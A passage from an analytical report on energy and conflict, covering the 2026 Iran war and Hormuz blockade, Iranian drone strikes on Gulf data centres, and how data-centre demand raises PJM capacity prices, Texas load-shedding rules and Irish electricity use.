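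The third cost was investment. Venezuela had produced more than 3 million barrels a day twenty years earlier and now produced fewer than 1 million. Restoring that output would cost an estimated $100 billion over ten years. Trump said that American companies wanted to go in "so badly", but ConocoPhillips called it premature to speculate about investing, and the head of Exxon Mobil had recalled that Venezuela had already seized his company's assets twice. She concluded that the administration had considered the first two costs but largely overlooked this one.

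She suspects that Venezuela will prove an outlier, since the administration also wanted to remove Maduro, reduce immigration, put pressure on Cuba and push rivals out of the region, and since other targets would provoke stronger resistance. These are reasonable points, but the case fits none of the types in her table. The raid was not a gambit, because Venezuela did not threaten the survival of the United States, or a campaign, because it did not serve an existing war, and capturing a president is more than a spat. It is closest to something she mentions at the end of her book, where a state changes the government of an oil producer to change what happens to the oil. The difficulties she describes apply mostly to armies that take and hold oil fields, and a strong country that can coerce the people who run the fields may avoid most of them.

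Later events have weakened her argument about investment but not refuted it. According to Phenomenal World's *Oil Wars* (2026), Delcy Rodríguez, who had been Maduro's vice president, took over and rewrote the oil law, opening the industry to private owners. *Oil Giants Eye Venezuela As Middle East Energy Disruption Fuels Investment Rush* (Scott, 2026) reported that by June, oil companies large and small were seriously reconsidering Venezuela because war had disrupted supplies in the Middle East. On 28 August, Trump announced an agreement that gives the United States a stake in Venezuela's oil reserves. He called it "the biggest oil deal in world history" (quoted in Ziemer and Johnston, 2026, *A New U.S.-Venezuelan Oil Partnership*). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond 'Drill, Baby, Drill'* describes the agreement as the American government's purchase of a majority stake in a Venezuelan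 oil company.

A government that owns the company has less need to persuade Exxon, but someone still has to find the $100 billion and pump the reserves. A campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *Trump Accused of Using Iran War Energy Crisis* (2026) said the reserves would do nothing to lower families' bills today. Her organisation also called the deal a resource grab, a charge that is hard to dismiss because the president had described his aim in nearly those terms.

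However, Venezuela is poor evidence that shortage leads to war. Oil was cheap in January 2026, as Meierding notes, and American drivers were not queuing for petrol. The United States acted because it could do so easily and because its president believed that controlling oil makes a country richer. Meierding had warned in her book that this belief could become self-fulfilling. If leaders expect others to seize oil, they start to hoard it and restrict trade, which leaves fewer peaceful ways to get it.

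The raid also counts against the idea that importers protect oil states. In 2011 de Soysa and colleagues cited Venezuela as an exporter that could safely insult the United States because it sent almost 60 percent of its oil exports there. But by 2026 Venezuelan output had collapsed, partly because of American sanctions, so there was much less trade left to protect.

### Violence inside countries

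The link between oil and violence is stronger inside countries than between them. Kikuta calls the evidence on conflict within states ample and the evidence on wars between states mixed. Oil Change International, a group that campaigns against fossil fuels, cites an estimate that oil-producing countries are 50 percent more likely to have civil wars. It also blames oil for the Nigerian army's attacks in the 1990s on the Ogoni people, who opposed Shell's operations on their land.

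Meierding's four costs help explain the difference. Rebels in an oil region already live there, so they do not have to invade or occupy it, and foreign armies rarely intervene to defend a government's ownership of its own wells. Deals are also hard to keep, because a government that promises a region a share of the oil money in return for disarmament has less reason to pay once the rebels have disarmed. As with petro-aggression, though, these conflicts come from the income that oil brings and who receives it, so they provide little evidence about what people do when they cannot get enough energy.

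Fuel protests are more relevant to that. Meierding's *Explaining the Oil Wars Myth*, another chapter of her book, recounts that during the 1973–74 shortage, American truckers mounted violent blockades over fuel prices and drivers fought at filling stations. In the second oil crisis, truckers' protests set off riots, and in May 1979 someone shot and killed a driver in a petrol queue. The United States did not come close to running out of oil in either crisis.

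Poorer or less democratic countries have had far worse unrest over fuel. In November 2019 Iran's government raised the price of petrol overnight by at least half, and its security forces killed hundreds of people in the protests that followed. After Kazakhstan removed price limits on a common car fuel in January 2022, protests spread across the country, more than 200 people died, and the president called in Russian-led troops. Later that year Sri Lanka ran out of foreign currency to pay for fuel, and crowds occupied the president's residence and drove him from the country. The columnist Mihir Sharma, interviewed in *Oil, inflation, unrest* (Otchere, 2026), expects the 2026 war with Iran to cause currency crises and disorder far from the fighting.

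These cases became famous because they turned violent, and many increases in fuel prices lead to nothing worse than complaints. Fuel was also rarely the only grievance; Iranians and Kazakhs had many other reasons to be angry with their rulers. But in each case, prices jumped suddenly or supplies ran out after the government had taken responsibility for keeping fuel cheap and available. People therefore blamed their own government rather than whoever was using the fuel they could not get. Giving way on the price does not always end the unrest. France's government dropped a planned rise in fuel tax in December 2018, after weeks of roadblocks and riots, but by then the protesters had other demands, and they kept marching for months.

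## The Iran war of 2026: oil supplies and data centres as targets

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. In response, Iran attacked ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the tanker route out of the Persian Gulf between Iran and Oman, and the world lost more oil than in any earlier crisis. Before sunrise the next day, Iranian drones also hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, describes this as the first use of physical weapons against the public cloud, the shared computing that companies rent out over the internet.

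### From the first strikes to the blockade

The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and his son Mojtaba soon replaced him. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases in the Gulf states. Ferragamo (2026) reports in *The Strait of Hormuz* that ship traffic through the strait fell by 70 percent almost at once. On 4 March Iran declared the strait closed. It laid mines and seized ships, and by 21 April about 2,000 vessels and 20,000 sailors were stuck in the Gulf.

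Pakistan arranged a two-week ceasefire on 8 April. Talks in Islamabad then failed, and on 13 April the US Navy began stopping ships travelling to or from Iranian ports, while Iran continued to restrict other shipping. President Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum on 17 June that ended both blockades and allowed 60 days for talks on harder matters, such as Iran's nuclear programme. The truce collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked several merchant ships, and the US resumed its blockade within a week. In August the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to continue it indefinitely, according to The Straits Times' *US eyes indefinite Iran naval blockade as oil supply shortfall deepens* (2026).

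By early December the two sides had not made peace, but any fighting was on a smaller scale than in March. The Irish Times' *Oil extends decline on signs of continuing US-Iran diplomacy* (2026) reported that Trump held off on new air strikes after his party lost Congress in November, but threatened to resume them next year if talks fail. Iran has set seven conditions for peace. Ship & Bunker's *Alleged U.S./Iran Peace Progress Causes Massive 7% Plunge In Oil Prices* (2026) reported that they include an end to the blockade, the withdrawal of American forces and compensation for war damage, and that Washington has largely rejected them. Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said in October that the Americans had accepted some of the conditions.

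Attacks on shipping have continued throughout. There had been more than 90 by mid-October, and the crisis has killed at least 24 sailors. Around 1 December, the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard said a third tanker had caught fire after hitting a mine on a route Iran does not authorise. The Jerusalem Post's headline was *Three oil tankers sink in Hormuz*, but the Guard's statement, which is only one side's account, describes a fire.

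### The largest loss of oil on record

Before the war, about 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through the strait, a fifth of the world's supply. In March very little got through, and the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) called this the largest supply disruption in the market's history. Gulf producers had few other export routes, so their storage tanks began to fill. By mid-March they had cut output by at least 10 million barrels a day, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA: Middle East war triggers the largest supply disruption in history* (2026).

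The table shows world oil supply through the year, using figures from successive IEA reports. The February, May and August figures are calculated from the changes the agency gave.

| Month (2026) | World oil supply (million barrels a day) | Situation in the strait |
|---|---|---|
| February | 107.9 | Open until the last day of the month |
| April | 95.1 | Mostly closed; American blockade of Iran begins |
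| May | 94.7 | Mostly closed; American blockade continues |
| June | 98.8 | Memorandum signed; some tankers pass |
| August | 100.1 | Truce over; American blockade back in force |
| October | 105.4 | Oil shipments back to about 82 percent of the pre-war level, despite attacks |

By April world oil supply had fallen by 12.8 million barrels a day, almost three times the Arab production cuts of 1973. The world now produces nearly twice as much oil as it did then, so the gap between the two losses is smaller as a share of supply. The 2026 loss was about 12 percent, compared with 7.5 percent in 1973 and 10.1 percent in the Suez crisis of 1956.

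Brent crude, the main international benchmark, passed $100 a barrel on 8 March for the first time in four years and peaked at $126. It was still near $115 on 29 October, The Straits Times reported, although supply had almost recovered. Part of that price reflected fear of what might happen next. When Iran said on 2 November that mediation was making progress, Brent fell 7.7 percent by the middle of the trading day, although oil production had not changed.

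People used much less oil than forecasters expected. In May the IEA predicted that demand in the second quarter would be 2.45 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier, with chemical plants and airlines cutting back most. In November the agency put the fall at 5 million, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). Some of the fall was involuntary. Most of the crude that normally passes through the strait goes to Asia, where several countries had fuel shortages and blackouts.

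Governments also released oil from the emergency stocks that large importers have kept since the 1970s, in the biggest release the IEA has ever arranged. A stock equal to 90 days of imports could in theory fill a 12 percent gap for about two years. But countries did not share the loss equally, and some of those hit hardest, such as Vietnam, are not IEA members and are not obliged to hold such stocks. Stored crude oil is also of limited use when the shortage is of refined fuel. In November exports of refined products from the Gulf were still disrupted, and the IEA was relying on faster releases of diesel stocks until the world's refineries could catch up.

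Crude supply recovered fairly quickly, probably because producers had shut many of their wells for lack of tankers rather than lost them to bombs. Kuwait's wells could not restart as quickly in 1991 because Iraqi troops had set them on fire. In June 2026 alone, world output rose by 4.1 million barrels a day once Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and others could ship oil again, according to the Oil & Gas Journal. By mid-October the Middle East was exporting slightly more oil than before the war, partly by routes that avoid the strait.

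### Energy as a cause and energy as a weapon

American officials said the attack was meant to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, to bring down its government and to punish it for killing thousands of protesters that winter. Taking Iran's oil and gas was also a stated aim, so energy played some part in the decision. Trump had announced eight weeks earlier that he would "take back the oil" of Venezuela.

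Still, oil was probably not the main cause. The United States had no shortage, and it had been in dispute with Iran over the nuclear programme for more than twenty years. Both the United States and Israel had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, lobbied Trump for the new attack. The nuclear case for war could have persuaded Trump even though it had weaknesses. American intelligence had reported that Iran posed no threat to the United States and would need until 2035 to build missiles that could reach it.

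Trump could have gone to war for oil even though the war put a fifth of the world's supply at risk, because he did not believe the risk was serious. His top military advisers warned him that Iran might close the Strait of Hormuz, but he told his team that Iran would probably give in first and that American forces could reopen the strait if it did not. He misjudged Iran's strength relative to America's, and misjudgement of this kind is the first of Fearon's explanations for why bargaining fails. The raid on Caracas may have encouraged the mistake, because removing Venezuela's president had produced a successor who cooperated. In Iran, the leader's death brought his son to power, and the tankers stopped.

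Once the war had begun, both sides used energy as a weapon. Unable to defeat the American armed forces, Iran could still raise the price of petrol for American voters. Iranian state television calls the closure of the Strait of Hormuz defensive, and Press TV's *Iran turns Strait of Hormuz into Washington’s biggest dilemma* (2026) describes the strait as Iran's most significant means of pressure. It also credits high energy prices with helping to defeat the Republicans in November. This account is self-interested, though many American commentators drew a similar conclusion. The American blockade puts the same kind of pressure on Iran, which depends on selling oil abroad.

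Over the summer, control of the strait itself also came into dispute. Iran claims sovereignty over it and has threatened to charge ships a fee, while Trump announced in July that he would take a 20 percent toll on cargo. Ferragamo quotes the defence analyst Max Boot, who wrote that Iran had learned it could hold the world hostage this way and was in no hurry to stop. Neither government wants the other to control the strait, which makes this dispute harder to settle than one over quantities of oil.

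That may help explain why the June memorandum failed so quickly. Iran could punish a breach by closing the strait again within days, and the United States could do so by restoring its blockade. In 1974 a similar ability to retaliate helped keep the United States and Saudi Arabia to their deal. But on 27 June a shipping centre run by the US Navy announced a wider route along the Omani side of the strait, which challenged Iran's control. If ships could pass safely without Iran's permission, Iran would lose its strongest leverage while its nuclear programme was still under negotiation. Iran attacked ships on or near 6 July. A power shift of this kind fits the timing well, although other events also strained the truce. Israel had kept striking Lebanon, which Iran called a violation, and Ferragamo describes attacks by both Iran and the United States in the days before the collapse.

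The failure made another deal harder to reach. Press TV now asks whether Washington can be trusted to honour a second agreement, and Americans who remember July have reason to ask the same about Tehran. The blockade costs Iran more each month. Iran's position is closer to Iraq's in 1990 than to Japan's in 1941, because it has plenty of oil but is losing the income from it. These growing losses give it some reason to fight soon, and in early December it was threatening to break the blockade by force. Stephen N R reports in *US challenges Iran over Hormuz blockade* that American officials dared it to try.

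The large Asian importers lost the most oil, but none of them entered the war to get their supply back. They rationed fuel, bought from other suppliers and negotiated with Iran, which in April let seven stranded Malaysian ships leave. This is the largest oil shortage on record, so their restraint is useful evidence against the idea that shortage alone drives countries to attack. But it has the same limit as the evidence from 1973. The importers had little hope of forcing open a strait that the US Navy was struggling to reopen, and they could expect the Americans to keep trying.

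### The drones that hit Amazon

On 1 March, Iran struck two data centres in the Emirates that belonged to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services. It used Shaheds, long-range drones that explode on impact. In Bahrain the same morning, debris from a nearby strike damaged a third Amazon site.

Banking, payment systems and consumer services failed in the Emirates and elsewhere in the region. Amazon advised its customers to move their work to data centres outside the war zone. Customers can often do this because a cloud company keeps computers in many countries, and their software can run on any of them. In 1944, by contrast, when American bombers destroyed Germany's synthetic fuel plants, the German air force had nowhere else to get its petrol.

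RUSI's researchers think it highly likely that Iran hit the Emirati sites on purpose. Iran had been striking targets in the Gulf fairly accurately, and data centres are large buildings. After the attack, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of targets the Revolutionary Guard considered legitimate, including the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. The damage in Bahrain looks more like an accident caused by falling debris.

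The Guard told Iranian state media that it wanted to find out what part these sites played in supporting enemy armies and intelligence services. Only Iran has given this reason, and it is a strange justification because it implies that the Guard did not already know. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran could tell whether American or Israeli forces were using these particular buildings. Iran's general suspicion was reasonable, however, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a $9 billion cloud contract with the Pentagon, and Amazon hosts Maven, an American military system built by the software company Palantir. Amazon and Google have also worked for the Israeli army for years.

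Iran had other reasons to strike the data centres, regardless of what they were used for. The Gulf monarchies have spent heavily to attract technology companies and reduce their dependence on oil, and they promote themselves as safe places to invest. Strikes on data centres damage that reputation and hurt companies whose shares have driven much of the growth in the American stock market. RUSI describes both the strikes and the closure of the strait as ways for a weaker country to harm a stronger one and its allies.

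The laws of war offer data centres uncertain protection. An army may attack a military data centre but not a civilian one. When a data centre serves both, an attacker has to show that the military gain outweighs the harm to civilians. Cloud companies do not publish lists of their customers or say where each customer's data is stored, and the work can move between countries. An attacker therefore cannot reliably judge what it would hit. RUSI doubts that even proof of military use would have justified cutting off so many civilians. It adds that the United States and Israel have also attacked Iran's digital infrastructure, physically and by hacking.

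Iran attacked the data centres because people in other countries relied on them for money, trade and possibly military planning. It did not object to how much power they used, and it would have gained no energy by destroying them. The conflict was between humans, and AI systems had no part in starting it. Energy played an indirect part, since cheap power was one reason the data centres had been built within range of Iranian drones.

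### The threat to AI data centres

The sites that Iran hit in March were not AI data centres, according to *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers* (Landymore, 2026), but Iranian officials have since threatened those too. In October, Rezaei warned that the region's cables, data centres and AI sites would be at risk of attack if heavy fighting resumed (*Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities*, Fortune, 2026). He repeated the warning to CNN on 30 November. According to *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026), he said that an attack could set off the "greatest economic crisis of the century" and that no American family's wealth would escape it.

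Iran's threats are about what it would do if attacked again, so they are at least partly meant to prevent an attack. Al-Monitor's *From Hormuz to data centers* (2026) interprets them as warnings that another war would be too damaging for Washington and its allies. For the warnings to work, Iran has to convince Americans that it can hit the sites and that losing them would hurt.

Iran can probably hit some data centres. The Emirates had shot down 2,265 Iranian drones and 551 ballistic missiles by 10 May, but drones reached two data centres on the second day of the war. A data centre cannot be moved or hidden, and an attacker could stop its computers without destroying the building, by cutting off its electricity or cooling.

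The economic claim is much more doubtful. The United States, Europe and China account for about 85 percent of data-centre electricity demand, so the Gulf accounts for only part of the remaining 15 percent. Losing all of the Gulf's data centres would seriously hurt the companies that own them but leave most of the world's computing untouched. Rezaei is relying on investors to panic, and they might, because technology shares are expensive and their prices depend on confidence that the building boom will continue. But a fall in share prices would be much less severe than the crisis he describes. Even the closing of the strait, which did far more physical damage to the world economy, did not cause a crisis on that scale.

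Some Americans were not frightened by Iran's threat. Landymore describes many social media posts that jokingly begged Iran to carry it out, a few of which gave the location of a data centre near the poster's home. The posters' complaints about data centres had little to do with the Gulf.

AI data centres may be harder to replace than the data centres Iran has already hit. A bank can move its payment software to another country using a modest number of ordinary computers, but moving the training of a large AI model requires thousands of specialised chips and the power to run them. Companies rarely leave such chips idle, so few are available at short notice. The more a state's army or economy depends on AI, the more an enemy gains by destroying the computers that run it. Data centres are starting to resemble refineries and power stations as targets, which armies have attacked for as long as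 they have had aircraft.

### Building AI in the Gulf after the strikes

American companies have put data centres in the Gulf because land and energy are cheap there, governments with large investment funds will share the cost, and the region lies between Europe and Asia. RUSI points out that all of these attractions remain. Cook's report at the end of November still described many American AI sites in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and Rezaei's threat was aimed partly at sites under development. Neither suggests that the companies have left.

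But the war has made the region a riskier place to build data centres. Investors had treated the Gulf states as neutral ground, and Iran has shown that it will attack them for hosting American companies. Iran's Houthi allies in Yemen are now a threat too. In October they repeatedly attacked Riyadh's international airport, killing 12 people in one strike. Somebody will have to pay for air defences, thicker walls and spare capacity in other countries. RUSI thinks governments now need to decide whether to require physical protection for foreign-owned data centres, and what the owners should contribute.

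The war has probably affected electricity prices differently inside and outside the Gulf. Oil and gas that producers cannot export can still run local power stations, so electricity for a data centre in Abu Dhabi has not necessarily become more expensive to generate. Importing countries are worse off. About a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas passed through the Strait of Hormuz before the war, and Europe bought 12 to 14 percent of its supply from Qatar. Where gas-fired plants set the price of electricity, more expensive gas raises bills for data centres and everyone else on the grid.

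Much of the Gulf's appeal was that it had energy to spare. Companies that move projects to Europe or the United States to avoid the region will need just as much electricity from grids that are already under strain.

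## Households and data centres on the same grid: the eastern United States and Ireland

PJM Interconnection runs one of those strained grids, supplying 67 million people in Washington, D.C., and 13 states across much of the eastern United States. Its territory includes northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world. Since June 2025, the price of keeping enough power stations available in PJM's territory has been roughly ten times what it was before, and data centres are one of the main reasons. In Ireland, data centres use almost a quarter of all electricity, and the regulator has used rules to ration new connections. Opponents of data centres in the United States have used hearings, courts and elections, with very little violence.

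### How PJM's capacity auction works

Customers in PJM pay for energy and for capacity. Energy is the electricity they use. Capacity is a promise by the owner of a power station to have it available when demand peaks, for instance on a hot July afternoon. Some stations run for only a few days a year and could not survive on what they earn from energy, so PJM also pays them to be ready. It sets that payment in a capacity auction, which has four steps:

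1. PJM forecasts the highest demand it will face, normally about three years ahead, and adds a reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather. It aims for a supply so large that shortages would force it to cut customers off only once in ten years.
2. Owners of power stations state the lowest payment they would accept. PJM counts only the output it can rely on in an emergency, so a solar farm counts for much less than a gas plant of the same size. Large electricity users can also offer to cut their own use.
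3. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and works upwards until it has enough. Every station it accepts receives the same final price, including those that asked for less.
4. PJM charges the cost to utilities and other suppliers, roughly in proportion to how much their customers use at peak times, and they pass it on in bills.

Suppose a small region needs 100 megawatts, leaving reserves aside. Old power stations offer exactly that much for $50 per megawatt per day, and a newer one offers another 10 megawatts for $250. The price is $50, so customers pay $5,000 a day in total. Then a new data centre needs 5 megawatts. PJM has to accept part of the newer station's offer, which raises the price paid to every station to $250 per megawatt. The data centre pays $1,250 a day, at the same rate as everyone else, but the existing customers' bill rises from $5,000 to $25,000. The extra $20,000 goes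 to the owners of the old power stations, who supply no more than before.

### What it costs a household

The prices and total costs below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). A delivery year runs from June to May. The data-centre column shows how much less each auction would have cost without data centres, as estimated by Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets. The last column is calculated for a household that requires PJM to buy 2.5 kilowatts of capacity.

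| Delivery year | Price per megawatt per day | Total cost (billions) | Part due to data centres (billions) | Cost to the household per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 | No estimate | $2.20 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 | $9.3 | $20.50 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 | $7.3 | $25.00 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 | $6.5 | $25.40 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 | $6.3 | $24.70 |

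At $325 per megawatt per day, a kilowatt costs 32.5 cents a day, so the household's 2.5 kilowatts cost about 81 cents a day, or $24.70 a month. The monitor attributes 38 percent of the latest auction's cost to data centres, which would be about $9.40 of the monthly payment.

The monitor's figures for actual costs are similar. According to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026), data centres added $11.11 to the wholesale cost of each megawatt-hour between January and June 2026 by raising capacity prices. A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would therefore have paid about $10 a month extra. This excludes any effect on energy prices or the cost of transmission lines, which Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, thinks data centres have also raised.

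Most of the recent rise in wholesale costs came from energy, though. For the same household, the wholesale cost of electricity rose from about $69 a month in the first half of 2025 to $103 a year later. Energy accounted for $21 of the increase and capacity for $12. Much of the energy increase came in January, when a megawatt-hour cost nearly four times as much as in March. Industrial Info Resources, an energy research company, points out that how much of the increase is passed on to a household, and how soon, depends on its utility and on state regulators.

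Capacity would have become much more expensive even without data centres. Subtracting the monitor's estimate from each total leaves $5.4 billion for 2025/26 and about $10 billion for 2028/29, compared with $2.2 billion for all customers in 2024/25. Old coal plants have closed, and PJM began to count power stations more strictly in 2025/26. Most of Virginia also rejoined the auction that year, so the later totals cover more customers.

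SemiAnalysis, a research company that sells data on how data centres get their power, puts more of the blame on PJM. It rebuilt PJM's reliability model and estimates that errors in the original will have cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Both this estimate and the monitor's could be right. When supply is this tight, removing any one of several causes would lower the price a lot, so the separate estimates can add up to more than the whole increase.

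The monitor's estimate for data centres has also fallen while their demand has grown, partly because the price is now capped. S&P Global (2026) reports that the $9.3 billion for 2025/26 led state and federal politicians to object on behalf of their voters. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, negotiated the cap with PJM, and the price has been at the cap in all three auctions since. PJM calculates that without the cap the latest price would have been about $555, which would have cost customers another $13.3 billion and the example household about $42 a month.

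In PJM's simulation, that extra money would have bought only 77 megawatts more capacity, because the owners of nearly every available power station had already offered their capacity for less. PJM warns that a cap can discourage investment, and it does not know what owners would have offered if they had expected no cap. But a price eleven times that of 2024/25 attracted only 525 megawatts of new capacity. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) attributes the weak response to obstacles that a higher price does not remove, and to investors' uncertainty about how many data centres will open and how PJM will change its rules.

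PJM therefore could not buy all the capacity it wanted. PJM (2026) announced in July that it was 6,831 megawatts short of its target for 2028/29, after falling about 6,500 short for 2027/28. It will have a reserve of 14.7 percent above expected peak demand instead of 20 percent. This makes it more likely that a heatwave combined with several breakdowns, which PJM could have coped with before, will force it to cut some customers off, though it does not mean that blackouts are likely in a given year.

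### Paying for data centres that may never open

PJM buys capacity for the demand it forecasts, so customers can pay for the capacity to serve a data centre years before it uses any electricity. In the auction for 2027/28, PJM (2025) attributed nearly 5,100 of the 5,250 megawatts of growth in forecast peak demand to data centres. PJM's market monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the auction's cost to data centres, including $6.2 billion to those not yet built, according to Energy Central's *Data centers were 40% of PJM capacity costs in last auction*.

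Forecasting this demand is hard because developers often ask several utilities for power for the same project and then build it in only one place. Other projects never get the funding, chips or local approval they need. PJM relies largely on utilities to report expected demand. A utility that expects growth can justify building more lines, on which it earns a regulated profit, so it has little reason to doubt a developer's plans.

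By November 2026 utilities had lowered their forecasts. PJM had been planning a special purchase of about 6,800 megawatts to fill the gap left by the July auction. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies now think it may need to buy as little as 630 megawatts (Howland 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). If the new forecasts are right, most of the expected shortfall will not occur.

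Officials who represent household customers in several states, with the market monitor's support, have asked PJM to delay its next auction, planned for December, until it takes data centres out of the forecast. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports their argument that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily and would threaten the grid's reliability. PJM has reason to be cautious, because underestimating demand can leave people without power, while overestimating it wastes money. But the cost of this caution would fall mostly on customers other than the data centre developers whose plans are uncertain.

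### When more demand lowers prices

A new data centre can also make electricity cheaper for its neighbours. Much of a household's bill pays for wires, poles and substations, which cost about the same however much electricity flows through them. Suppose a local grid costs $100 million a year to run and its customers use a billion kilowatt-hours, so each kilowatt-hour carries a charge of 10 cents. If the existing grid could also serve a data centre that uses 250 million kilowatt-hours, the charge would fall to 8 cents. If the data centre needed a new line and substation costing $40 million a year, the charge would rise to 11.2 cents. The charge would stay at 10 cents if the new equipment cost $25 million a year, or 10 cents for each kilowatt-hour the data centre uses.

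The charge falls when serving the new customer costs less per kilowatt-hour than existing customers pay. This is most likely where a factory has closed and left lines and power stations underused, or where the data centre can cut its use at peak times. It is least likely where the grid has no spare capacity.

Researchers at the US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle Group compared electricity demand and prices across US states between 2019 and 2024. In states where demand grew the most, the average price tended to fall after inflation, or rise by less than elsewhere. North Dakota had the fastest growth in demand, much of it from data centres, and its average price fell. The researchers cautioned that the pattern might not last if new supply became more expensive.

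PJM's accounts show the same effect on a small scale. Total transmission costs rose by 8.3 percent between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but the cost per megawatt-hour rose by only 5.6 percent, because customers used more electricity.

The comparison of states is good evidence that growing demand need not raise prices, but weaker evidence that households benefit from it. Large users usually pay less per kilowatt-hour than homes do. If households use a billion kilowatt-hours at 15 cents and a data centre then buys 250 million at 8 cents, the average price falls to 13.6 cents even though no household pays less. Companies also prefer to build where electricity is cheap and plentiful, so low prices may attract demand rather than result from it.

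The study's timing matters more than either objection. Its data end in 2024, and PJM's customers began paying the higher capacity prices in June 2025. Until then PJM's reserve was several percentage points above its target, and new users could share the cost of the spare power stations. Now almost every station on offer is already in use, and in PJM at least, the cost of finding more has probably outweighed the savings on wires.

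### Promises to pay

On 4 March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other data-centre companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price rises caused by the power and equipment they need. Microsoft had made a similar promise in January. Bowring told Utility Dive, a trade publication, that the companies cannot keep this pledge under PJM's current rules.

In the small region with 105 megawatts of demand, for example, the data centre pays its full share of the capacity cost. Even if it also paid for its own power lines, the other customers would still pay $20,000 a day more, because its arrival raised the price for everyone. To avoid leaving them worse off, it would have to cover that $20,000 a day as well, or stay out of their capacity auction.

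Bowring prefers the second solution. He wants data centres to arrange their own new power stations where they can. PJM would hold a separate auction for the rest, with 15-year contracts. In the example, the older customers would go back to paying $50 and only the data centre would pay $250. If a planned data centre never opened, households would not have paid for its capacity.

A separate auction would treat old and new customers differently even when they use electricity in the same way. A family that moves into a new house also adds to peak demand, and nobody proposes a separate auction for new houses. Owners of old power stations would object too, because they could no longer sell to whoever pays most. These objections are reasonable, but a single large data centre can add as much demand as a city, so a special rule for data centres is easier to defend than one for new houses.

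PJM has moved partway towards Bowring's plan. In January the White House and the governors of all 13 states set out principles for adding new power stations, and PJM then designed its special purchase to follow them. PJM would offer contracts of up to 15 years at an average of no more than $555 per megawatt per day, and charge the cost to areas where demand from large users is growing.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity markets, ruled on the plan on 29 September. PJM says FERC largely accepted the plan but suspended it for five months. Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*, describes the approval as only partial and the objections as mainly about who would pay. PJM (2026) filed a new version a month later and hopes to take bids in March 2027. By then, the companies' pledge will have been in place for a year without a rule in PJM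 to enforce it.

Households and technology companies share a regulator that could make a deal between them binding, but someone has to write the deal first. PJM's efforts to do so have run into disagreements among 13 states, a federal commission, utilities, power-station owners and the technology companies. Households bear most of the cost of the delay, while the owners of existing power stations profit from it.

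### Who loses power first

High prices determine who pays for electricity, but in a severe shortage the grid operator has to decide who gets any. The whole grid can fail if demand exceeds supply for more than a few moments, so operators order utilities to disconnect some customers. Utilities usually switch off neighbourhoods in turn and try to spare the lines that serve hospitals and other essential services.

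In February 2021 a winter storm froze power stations and gas wells in Texas, and more than four million homes and businesses lost power, some for days. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm. Texas has since attracted many data centres, and its legislature decided in 2025 that they should not stay on while homes lose power.

The law, Senate Bill 6, applies to users of 75 megawatts or more. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut them off in an emergency of this kind, with exceptions for critical facilities. Before that point, the grid operator can tell large users to switch to their backup generators, and it can pay others to reduce demand voluntarily. Developers must disclose whether they have requested a similar connection elsewhere in Texas and pay at least $100,000 for the first study of their request. This should discourage some speculative applications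 of the kind that have distorted PJM's forecasts.

Cutting off a 300-megawatt data centre on a freezing night can free enough power for 100,000 homes, if each draws 3 kilowatts. Most data centres have diesel generators that can keep them running for a while, and a company training an AI model can usually save its progress and continue later, but people without heating can't wait. Switching off data centres can also do harm, because some run software for banks, emergency services or hospitals, but their owners can plan for it and move work elsewhere.

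PJM proposed a rule with a similar purpose, which would have let it reduce supply to large users that had not brought matching new generation with them. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October 2026, finding that it intruded on the states' powers and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Texas had an easier task because most of the state is on its own grid, which lies within the state's borders and largely outside FERC's control.

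The Texas law reserves electricity for the uses people can least do without. Protecting those uses removes the most dangerous part of a shortage, even if households still pay more than before.

### Ireland: rationing by rule

Ireland attracted data centres early, with low corporate taxes, a cool climate and good cables to Britain and the United States. The CSO, Ireland's statistics office, has measured data centres' electricity use since 2015.

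| Year | Data centres (TWh) | All other customers (TWh) | Data centres' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.2 | 23.4 | 5% |
| 2016 | 1.5 | 23.9 | 6% |
| 2017 | 1.8 | 24.0 | 7% |
| 2018 | 2.2 | 24.5 | 8% |
| 2019 | 2.5 | 24.0 | 9% |
| 2020 | 3.0 | 24.0 | 11% |
| 2021 | 4.0 | 24.5 | 14% |
| 2022 | 5.3 | 24.6 | 18% |
| 2023 | 6.3 | 24.2 | 21% |
| 2024 | 7.0 | 24.9 | 22% |
| 2025 | 7.7 | 25.3 | 23% |

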